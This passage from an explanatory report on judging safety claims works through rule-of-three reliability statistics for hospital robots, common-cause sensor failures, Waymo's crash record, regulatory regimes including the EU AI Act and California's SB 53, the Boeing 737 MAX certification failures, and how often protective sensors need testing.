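This is the rule of three. After *n* hours with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95% means that if the rate were that high or higher, *n* hours without a failure would occur at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower, because that chance would also depend on what else the hospital knew about the robots.

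| Limit to be shown | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the hospital's 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 41 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 41,000 years |

The hospital's own limit is in the third row, so it would need 41 years without a serious injury. If one injury occurred in that time, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the hospital would need 65 years in total. One year without a serious injury supports only a claim of fewer than three a year, which is 41 times the limit.

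The maker may be able to accumulate hours much faster. If it has 1,000 robots working the same hours in other hospitals, they will run for 3 million hours in about ten months. Those hours count only if the robots use the same software in similar conditions and the other hospitals report injuries. Robots working at night in empty basements would add hours quickly but provide very little evidence about safety in a crowded ward.

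### Adding a protective layer

The hospital can avoid most of the wait by splitting the problem between the main system and a protective layer, a separate part whose only job is to prevent or limit harm when the main system fails. Here, that layer is a sensor that cuts power to the wheels when someone is too close, whatever the navigation software is doing.

Suppose the logs record the navigation steering at someone five times a year across the fleet, and the sensor misses the person 1 time in 100, giving it a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. On the cautious assumption that every miss causes a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries across the fleet is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year, which is within the allowance of 0.073.

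Each half of the calculation needs far less evidence than the whole. Navigation errors are frequent enough to count. The rule of three works for trials as well as hours, so 300 sensor trials without a miss support a failure rate below 1 in 100. (If the sensor missed 1 time in 100, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%.) Two people could run those trials in a few days instead of waiting 41 years.

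But the margin is thin. At the same 95% confidence, navigation that made five errors in one year could really average as many as 10.5 a year. The expected injuries would then be 0.105 a year, which is over the allowance. The hospital could collect several years of logs, or run more trials to try to show that the sensor fails less often. About 430 trials without a miss would be enough even if navigation averaged 10.5 errors a year.

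The trials also have to resemble the real emergencies. If an engineer in a bright jacket walks in front of the robot 300 times, the result is weak evidence of how the robot would respond to a patient in a dark dressing gown, or one lying on the floor after a fall. Each robot's sensor has to act only about once every four years, so it could break without anyone noticing. The hospital therefore has to decide how often to test it.

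A more serious problem with multiplying 5 by 0.01 is that it assumes the sensor works as well when the navigation has gone wrong as it does at other times. Poor light or a shiny wet floor might impair both. If the sensor misses 1 person in 10 under the conditions that cause navigation errors, the expected number of injuries is 0.5 a year, about seven times the allowance. The hospital should therefore find out what conditions the five logged errors occurred in and run many of its trials in those conditions.

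### When both sensors fail together

A maker may add a second sensor to reduce missed detections. If each sensor misses 1 person in 100 and they fail independently, both should miss the same person 1 time in 10,000.

Safety engineers correct this figure for common-cause failures with a number called the beta factor, which is the share of a part's failures that also disable its twin. If *p* is the chance that one sensor fails and β is the beta factor, the chance that both fail is roughly

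βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With *p* at 0.01 and β at 5%, the terms are 0.0005 and 0.00009, which add up to about 6 in 10,000. The second sensor therefore makes the layer about 17 times less likely to fail, rather than the 100 times suggested by simple multiplication.

| Arrangement | Chance that every sensor misses |
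|---|---|
| Two sensors, no shared causes | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, 5% shared causes | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| Three sensors, 5% shared causes | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, 1% shared causes | 2.0 in 10,000 |

On this simple model, a third sensor of the same kind hardly helps, because the dirt or software error that blinds the first two will blind it too. A different type of sensor with its own power supply and window would help much more.

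The 61508 Association's worked example shows the same effect in a plant's emergency shutdown system. Either of the system's two shut-off valves can stop the flow, and the pair has a beta factor of 10%. Shared causes account for about nine-tenths of the chance that both valves fail. The association says that engineers typically use the most cautious beta factors without properly evaluating them. A cautious figure is better than an optimistic one, but the hospital should still ask the maker how it chose the figure and what it did to keep the sensors apart.

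The FAA lists many possible shared causes, including fluid leaks, loss of power, local fires, maintenance errors and a sensor that supplies several systems. To find them, analysts examine everything installed in the same part of the aircraft, then consider outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and then look for shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. The hospital could start by checking whether a cleaner could smear both sensors with the same wet cloth.

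### The limits of testing software

The table for the rule of three shows why testing cannot show that software meets the strictest limits. Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out, because a program with a hidden fault fails when it meets the inputs that expose the fault, and in ordinary use those inputs arrive more or less at random.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

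Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to show that fixing each fault and projecting the improvement forward would still require impractically long testing. For one program, the trend suggested that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required failure rate. Finding the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The shortest time for any of the six was 45,000 years.

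Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early, while the rarer ones remain. In tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures grew about 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

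Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This probably helps, but the calculated failure rate is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show this at the required level. Versions can fail together because different programmers can misunderstand the same difficult requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of the system's structure, can justify a claim of higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems need. Aircraft makers therefore do not rely on testing to show that their software meets the one-in-a-billion figure. The FAA expects them to control and check how they develop the software, and to design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic.

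These results are less discouraging for the hospital, because its limit of one in a million hours is a thousand times looser than the aviation figure and the protective layer further reduces what the hospital needs to show. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely but can be run quickly in tests. In theory, these could be tested to very high standards in a reasonable time. A simple protective layer may come close to this, which is a good reason to give it as little to do as possible.

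### Waymo's 271 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in America, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. This persuaded many people that road testing alone could not show in time whether driverless cars were as safe as human drivers.

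Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has covered almost that distance, driving 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% lower | 841 |
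| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93% lower | 87 |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 86% lower | 56 |
| Injury involving a motorcyclist | 82% lower | 36 |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. The gap is too large to be luck. At 95% confidence, Waymo's true average over that distance could be nearly eight crashes at most, which would still be about 87% below the human rate.

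Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths, but less severe crashes are common enough to provide evidence much sooner. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since the two usually have similar causes, although a rare software fault could cause deaths even if serious injuries fell.

The figures also resolve some of Koopman and Widen's objections. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all have fewer injury crashes with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, so for injury crashes the company has not moved risk onto them. Koopman and Widen also worried that robotaxis might brake oddly and be hit from behind more often, with the other driver always taking the blame. Waymo counts those crashes too, and its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human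 drivers.

The newer equipment in Waymo's cars does not seem to explain the result either. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

The comparison is still imperfect. The human record includes drunk drivers, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. None of its cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The analysis also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. It is strong evidence about Waymo's cars on the streets it covers, but weak evidence about how they would perform in a snowy town or how another company's cars would perform.

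### Averages and software updates

Waymo's overall injury crash rate was 82% lower than the human rate, but the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Most of this difference comes from the human drivers, who had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were 0.67 and 0.86. The 82% average therefore overstates the reduction that someone in Los Angeles should expect.

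A fleet-wide average can hide a much higher injury rate in one part of the hospital. Suppose the robots spend a tenth of their time on a dementia ward and cause ten serious injuries per million hours there, but none elsewhere. The fleet averages one per million hours, so the hospital meets its limit while patients on that ward face ten times the risk it meant to allow. The FAA guards against this in aircraft. If a failure can happen only in a certain phase of flight, such as landing, the maker has to meet the limit for that phase and cannot average the risk over the whole flight.

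Averages also don't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, but every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. The fleet's past average would not reflect this risk, because the company collected the data before the update.

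Updates also weaken the evidence already collected. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be. The only direct way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without trouble. If the robots' maker updates the software every three months, the fleet runs for only 18,250 hours on each version. By the rule of three, a failure-free record for one version supports a failure rate below about one in 6,000 hours.

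Discarding all the earlier evidence after every small change would be too strict. When an aircraft is modified, the FAA asks at least for an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The maker may show that the analysis still holds, or may have to redo much of it. Waymo combines results from many software versions to get enough miles, and relies on a separate safety review before it releases each one. Its crash statistics therefore show how well the company's whole process has worked so far, but cannot show that the latest version is as good as the earlier ones.

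A separate protective layer makes updates easier to manage. If the maker changes only the robots' navigation, the hospital has to count navigation errors again, but most of its evidence about the sensor still applies. The hospital should repeat some of the sensor trials, because the new software may make the robots approach people from different angles or at different speeds. If the update also changes the sensor's software, the hospital needs another 300 trials without a miss.

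## Reading what a regulatory regime assures

If a regulator has already examined the hospital's robots, the hospital may not need to repeat the work. But "approved" in a brochure could mean that government engineers spent years studying the design, or that the maker signed a declaration about its own product. How far the hospital can rely on the approval depends on the regime behind it, meaning the law and the bodies that enforce it.

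### What to ask about a regime

Five questions bring out most of the differences:

- Who has to show what, to whom, and is it before or after the product goes on sale?
- Can the regulator see the design?
- What happens when the software changes?
- What must the maker report once people are using the product?
- Who can halt its use?

How much the CE mark on a European product assures depends on who had to show that the product meets the standards. The security engineer Ross Anderson explains in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) that cars and many other products that can cause serious harm need explicit approval in the European Union, typically after tests in an independent laboratory. A toymaker, by contrast, puts the CE mark on its own toys to declare that they meet the standards. A CE mark on the hospital's robots might therefore be only the maker's word. Even that is useful, because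 a maker that has declared compliance has fewer excuses after an accident.

A regulator that reviews a product before sale may still look at very little of it. Anderson writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) budgets about half a day of engineering effort for each medical device, and that its engineers work from paperwork without handling the device. By comparison, he and his colleagues had two person-weeks when they helped evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

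Software changes can leave a buyer with a genuine certificate for a version that nobody runs any more. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, does not cover re-evaluation, so Anderson concludes that it cannot cope with products that receive monthly patches.

A regulator needs both accident reports and the power to halt a system's use. Without reports it has no reason to act, and even with them it can only issue warnings if it lacks that power.

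### Five regimes compared

The table applies the questions to aircraft, medical devices, cars and driverless taxis in the United States, and to AI under one European and one Californian law.

| Regime | What the maker must do before use | What the regulator can see | When the software changes | What the maker must report | Who can halt use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certification | Show the FAA that the design meets its rules | The whole design, though the maker's own staff do much of the checking | Significant changes need approval | Serious failures and defects | The FAA can ground the type |
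| Medical devices | Show the FDA that the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale | Documents and test results | Significant changes need a new submission, unless an agreed plan covers them | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | The FDA can order a recall |
| Road vehicles | Certify that the vehicle meets federal standards | Little before sale; afterwards it can test vehicles and demand records | No approval needed | Safety defects, and certain crashes involving automated driving | The federal regulator can order a recall |
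| California driverless permits | Apply to the state, giving test results and operating conditions | What the company submits | New approval if the operating conditions change | Collisions and operating data | The state can suspend the permit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in application) | Assess the system against the Act, usually without an outside examiner | Technical documents, and in some cases source code | New assessment after a substantial change, unless the original assessment covered it | Serious incidents | National authorities can order withdrawal |
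| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Published documents and some confidential summaries | New report for a substantially modified model | Critical safety incidents | Nobody, under this law |

A seller could truthfully call a product from any of these rows "compliant", but the word means something different in each. For an aircraft, it means the design has passed an examination against detailed rules. For a driverless taxi, it means the state allows the car on certain roads at certain speeds. For an AI model under SB 53, it means the developer has published a plan of its own choosing and is following it.

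### Cars and driverless taxis

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not approve a car before it goes on sale. It can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order a recall. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect in products already in use, and may be only a software update. Owners are not usually required to stop driving until the defect is corrected.

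The federal standards mostly cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. A robotaxi can meet all of them and still drive badly, so federal certification is very weak evidence that it drives well.

US law does not require carmakers to have their US models tested independently, but Anderson notes that most American makers do so because European rules made it the industry norm and American courts judge makers by that norm. Liability can therefore make up for part of what a regulatory regime leaves out, although a court case comes only after someone has been hurt.

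California requires more of driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. Another state body, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses companies to carry passengers. Each company must state the conditions in which its cars will operate, and its permit covers only those.

Suspending a permit is also much quicker than ordering a recall. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise with immediate effect, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which shows how much the regulator depends on what the company submits. Since July 2026, state law has also let police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks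 a traffic rule. Previously, police could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver to receive it.

### Medical software that changes after clearance

Many medical devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA calls this "clearance" and reserves "approval" for a more demanding review, mainly of the riskiest devices. A hospital manager who hears that a device is "FDA approved" should find out whether the speaker means approval or clearance.

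Makers generally have to go back to the FDA before changing a device significantly. This suits a hip implant better than AI software, which a maker may want to retrain every few months. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which let it authorise future changes in advance, as part of the original application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The plans appeal to makers because they avoid a new submission for each significant change, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

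The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking the FDA again, but the ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan.

Suppose a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays finds 95 of every 100 fractures. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it passes a test on images kept out of the training. The plan's value depends heavily on which earlier version the maker compares each update with. If each update may find one fracture fewer per 100 than the version before it, five updates could take the program from 95 to 90 while passing every test. If the maker applies the same allowance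 but always compares the update with the version the FDA reviewed, the program can never fall below 94. A hospital buying such software should ask which comparison the plan uses and what the latest test results were.

This is a sensible way to regulate software, and better than either freezing it or letting the maker change anything. It deals with changes the maker can foresee, but offers no protection against a change with effects nobody thought to test for.

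### Rules for AI

The EU AI Act puts its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the fields for stand-alone systems, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Some AI built into regulated products also counts as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, explain the system's limits to users, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate. For most stand-alone systems, the provider will check all this itself. The Act also adopts the idea behind the FDA's plans, so a change that the provider described in the original assessment will not need a new assessment.

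None of these duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation nine days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as lifts and toys take effect on 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

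The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements took effect. This is reasonable, since a duty to be "accurate" is hard to meet or enforce until someone has specified how accurate a system must be. But the delay means that a company selling CV-screening software in December 2026 cannot truthfully cite the high-risk rules as a reason to trust the software. The company may be preparing for the rules, and a buyer can ask to see the documents and write the duties into the contract.

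As well as postponing some rules, the amendment banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date for the ban.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek a penalty of up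 to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety thresholds. It sets no minimum safety level for models, requires no independent audit, and gives officials no power to stop a model. It does give outsiders a written commitment to compare with what the company does, and it makes a false commitment risky for the company. But an office that wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers gets almost no assurance from SB 53, because a wrong payment falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophic.

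### What happened to the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is the most demanding regime in the table, and it let through a design that killed 346 people.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

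The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore start the cycle and keep it going.

This first happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. The crew survived because a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the captain logged the warnings but not the remedy. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. The faulty sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

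On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight just after take-off. The crew apparently cut the power to the stabiliser, but it had already moved, so they had to keep pulling hard to hold the aircraft level. The flight data suggest they later restored the power. MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

### How a single sensor got through certification

The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. MCAS could still depend on one sensor because Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a rating for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's work. That rating also allowed a probability of failure 10,000 times higher than the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures.

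The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls and without exceptional skill, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance supported these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would make MCAS do so. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off violent shaking of the control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed, and pointed to the many alarms they faced at once.

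Boeing also had a simulator result from 2012 that contradicted its assumptions. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House committee found this result in at least six internal Boeing documents but found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

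The hospital should look for the same kind of assumption in its own documents. Suppose the robots' maker rates a steering fault as mild because "staff will press the stop button". A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 6 metres if staff take four seconds to press the button, and 15 metres if they take ten. The maker should have timed nurses during a busy shift, without warning them of the fault.

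### What the regulator did not know

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. It rechecked the hazard rating in a simulator and kept it, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. Hours after its managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports a government finding that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the changes.

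Boeing's own employees did much of the checking, under a programme in which the FAA authorises some of a maker's employees to act on its behalf. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. One authorised employee asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. The House committee found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

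Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS. It had agreed to cut at least $1 million from the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Notes of a 2013 meeting record a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

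The Joint Authorities Technical Review drew its members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), points out that most authorities delegate, and that the extent of delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe if the regulator stays involved. In this case, though, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

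*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The panel found that they had also correctly followed the Changed Product Rule, which lets manufacturers certify parts of a modified aircraft under older requirements. Some of the requirements applied to the MAX dated from 1967. The rule did not require Boeing and the FAA to study how all the changes worked together in the whole aircraft.

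### The grounding and what changed afterwards

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada, among others, grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

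The aircraft returned to service in the United States after the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. The FAA (2021) put the single sensor first on its list of safety issues, followed by the repeated commands. According to Anderson, MCAS now reads both sensors, acts only once per flight and pushes with limited force. Pilots have new training, and the FAA, instead of Boeing, checks each aircraft after manufacture.

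Congress passed a certification reform act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot.

Reform of the Changed Product Rule has been much slower. The inspector general's recommendation to update the rule was still open in mid-2026. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) shows that a committee was still working on the rule that April, seven and a half years after the first crash. In June the FAA (2026) proposed a wider update of its airliner rules, which it calls "deregulatory and relieving" and expects to cut costs without reducing safety.

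### What an informed outsider could have seen

Before the first crash, nobody outside Boeing and the FAA could realistically have identified the fault. Boeing had taken MCAS out of the manual, and the test pilot's result was in internal documents.

An outsider could have seen some warning signs. The MAX was the thirteenth model of an aircraft first certified in 1967. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the matter. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) also notes that Boeing, the FAA and the OIG itself were identifying problems with the delegation programme while the MAX was going through certification.

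These signs justified asking what was new in this model and who outside Boeing had checked it, and an airline could have insisted on an answer. But they weren't reason enough to refuse to fly. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their checks, and makers often modify old designs, so a passenger who avoided every such aircraft would have avoided many safe ones.

By November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA had publicly ordered new instructions for pilots, and Boeing had sent airlines a description of MCAS. An informed outsider knew that a nearly new aircraft had crashed, that a faulty sensor could cause its nose to pitch down, and that the interim protection depended on pilots responding correctly under pressure. On that evidence, it would have been reasonable to rely on the MAX less until Boeing had changed the software, even without knowing the FAA's forecast.

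### Lag, capture and aviation's safety record

One complaint critics make about regulation is that rules lag behind technology. Anderson observes that safety regimes tend to appear after a disaster or a scandal. The United States set up the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and its car safety regulator after a bestselling book exposed the industry. Existing standards also become outdated. A laboratory in 2000 might have required a lock to resist picking for ten minutes but ignored "bumping", a technique that had become a major threat by 2010. The delay to the AI Act and the slow work on the Changed Product Rule fit this pattern.

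The other complaint is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The House committee attributes the MAX crashes partly to capture. It describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

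An inquiry that began under a Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA, in this case over tests of pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The chairman's party matters because Democratic staff wrote the House report, and a reader might suspect them of a political motive.

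Ignorance explains the FAA's handling of MCAS better than capture does. The agency's experts had never properly examined the single sensor, so they raised no objection for managers to overrule. The international panel found that the FAA's Boeing office was short of staff and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technology. The distinction matters because a shortage of experts can be fixed with money, while capture requires different managers. The decision to keep the MAX flying in late 2018 is better evidence of capture, although an agency that was merely too cautious about acting on incomplete data might have done the same.

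Even so, aviation has a strong safety record. When the panel reported in 2019, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than a decade. The panel gives the FAA's certification process a major share of the credit. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure of a 95% fall in the US death rate per passenger in the 20 years before 2018.

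The record does not prove that certification was the cause. Anderson points out that aviation also has unusually strong incentives, since a crash is front-page news, destroys an extremely expensive aircraft and kills the pilots too. He compares this with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to hospital patients, and shows two pumps with the same model name that require nurses to press different keys to raise the dose. By the estimates he cites, pumps kill about as many people as cars do, but the deaths are scattered among patients who are already ill and attract little attention.

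Yet part of the difference is regulation. Pilots must train on each type of aircraft they fly, which gave makers a reason to standardise their cockpits. Nobody requires nurses to train on each type of pump they use. The most plausible explanation of aviation's safety record is that rules, public accidents and investigations reinforced one another over decades, as regulators learned from each crash what their rules had missed. A regime for a new technology has rules but not that history, so the hospital should trust it less than aircraft certification, even if the written rules are similar.

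It is useful to check whether a regulator has ever stopped a product against its maker's wishes. California stopped Cruise within weeks of a single injury. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash and had an alarming forecast, but it waited until after a second crash.

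## Judging what an inspection can show

An approval covers a design, but the hospital's 20 robots will get dirty, bumped and repaired after they arrive. Inspections can find the damage if they are frequent enough and test the right things. The inspector must also be free to report the findings.

### How often to test a protective layer

Each robot's protective sensor is needed so rarely that nobody will notice a failure until someone tests the sensor or the robot hits a person.

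Suppose such hidden faults arise at a steady rate of λ per operating hour, and a technician tests the sensor every *T* hours and repairs any fault at once. The chance that the sensor is faulty *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This chance is zero just after a test and climbs steadily to λT just before the next one, so its average is half of λT:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

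If each sensor develops one hidden fault per 100,000 operating hours and is tested once a year, after 3,650 hours of work, the average chance that it has a hidden fault at any given time is 3,650 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 2, or about 0.018. With five navigation errors a year across the fleet, the hospital should then expect 0.09 serious injuries a year, which is above its limit of 0.073. Testing every 2,000 hours would lower the chance of a hidden fault to 0.01, the figure the hospital assumed when it set its target.

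| Time between tests | Chance that a hidden fault has disabled the sensor | Expected serious injuries a year from hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| 3,650 hours (a year) | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| 2,000 hours (about 200 days) | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 920 hours (about 3 months) | 0.0046 | 0.023 |
| 10 hours (a working day) | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |

But the second row makes no allowance for a working sensor missing someone. If a working sensor also misses 1 person in 100, the two chances add up to about 0.02, and the expected number of injuries rises to 0.1 a year. To stay within the limit, the hospital would have to test every three months.

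A daily check would be better still. Each morning the robot could drive towards a padded post to confirm that the sensor stops it. The check would probably miss some kinds of fault, because a post is easier to detect than a patient in dark clothes. If the daily check finds nine faults in ten and a full yearly test finds the rest, the average chance of a hidden fault is about 0.002. Without the yearly test, the remaining faults would build up, and the average over five years would be about 0.009.

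The formula also assumes that testing does no damage. A technician who disconnects a sensor to test it may forget to reconnect it, and one who has misread the instructions may make the same mistake on all 20 robots. The inspection itself would then have introduced a common-cause failure. A simple precaution is to have a second person check each robot by stepping in front of it before it goes back to work.

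### Whether inspections reduce harm

It is hard to show that inspections improve safety. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces look worse than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without an inspection.

California's workplace safety regulator avoided both problems by choosing some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and their injuries cost 26% less. The study found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

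This is good evidence that inspections can work, but the inspectors were officials who could fine employers, and a consultant without that power might achieve less. The effect is also modest. Inspection can help maintain a sound system, but the hospital should not expect it to fix a bad one. If the hospital's robots injured people at twice the tolerable rate, a 9.4% reduction would still leave them at 1.8 times that rate.

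### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Many inspectors work for the company they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants needed a pollution audit every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

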